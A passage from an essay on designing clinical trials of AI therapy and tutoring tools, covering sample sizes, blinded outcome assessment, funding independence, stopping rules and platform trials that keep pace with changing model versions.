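The three-group trial assumes that therapy has an effect of 0.50 SD and divides participants in Scharpenberg and Brannath's proportions, so about 430 people get the AI, 440 get a therapist and 130 have to wait. The routine trial assumes a benefit of 0.20 SD across everyone offered the AI, which is optimistic if many never use it. *Principles and Guidelines* also proposes lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for new claims about AI, which would raise most of these sample sizes by about 60 per cent.

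Clients will usually know whether they had an AI, so they shouldn't be the only judges of whether it worked. Interviewers who don't know which treatment each client had can assess depression by telephone, and researchers can check records of sick leave, prescriptions and emergency visits. This is easier for an AI tutor, because pupils can take a standardized test without the software and someone outside the project can mark it.

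Public funding is preferable, as in the diabetes prevention trial. Companies often fund trials, and sometimes they support work that nobody else would. *A 2.5-Year Weight Management Program Using Noom Health* describes a 600-person trial that compares similar app programmes with and without a coach over 30 months. Noom paid for the trial, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York conducted it. If a company pays, the contract should let independent researchers hold and analyse the data and publish whatever they find.

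An independent committee should review the results partway through the trial, using stopping rules fixed in advance. The rules should require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because trials stopped early for benefit tend to overestimate it.

### Models that change faster than trials finish

This programme would take five years or more, and a company may replace its language model several times in a single year. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this as a problem that careful version control doesn't solve. A developer could fairly object that the final report would describe a product that is no longer sold.

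One response is to run a *platform trial*, which keeps the human-therapist and untreated groups open while researchers add new AI versions and drop old ones. They need only one set of approvals, one recruitment system and one team of therapists. Two versions tested at the same time could share their comparison groups, so testing both with the three-group design above would take about 1,430 people instead of 2,000.

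A platform trial saves less when versions are tested one after another. Kahan and colleagues advise comparing a treatment only with people who could have been assigned to it when they joined the trial. A version added in 2028 therefore needs comparison clients from 2028, since therapists, clients and attitudes to AI may have changed since 2026. The platform would still save the year or so it takes to set up a new trial.

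Some findings remain useful after the AI model that was tested has been replaced. If weekly check-ins double the number of people who finish a course, they will probably help with next year's version of the AI too, though perhaps less if it gets better at keeping people involved. Estimates of what therapists achieve in the same service remain useful for even longer.

The speed at which AI products change doesn't strengthen the case for relying on evidence about human-delivered services. A company that considers last year's trial of its own AI out of date can't reasonably rely on decades-old trials of therapists instead. If it can't afford a platform trial, it could run a trial with about 470 people in a few months, comparing the current version with a waiting-list control group.
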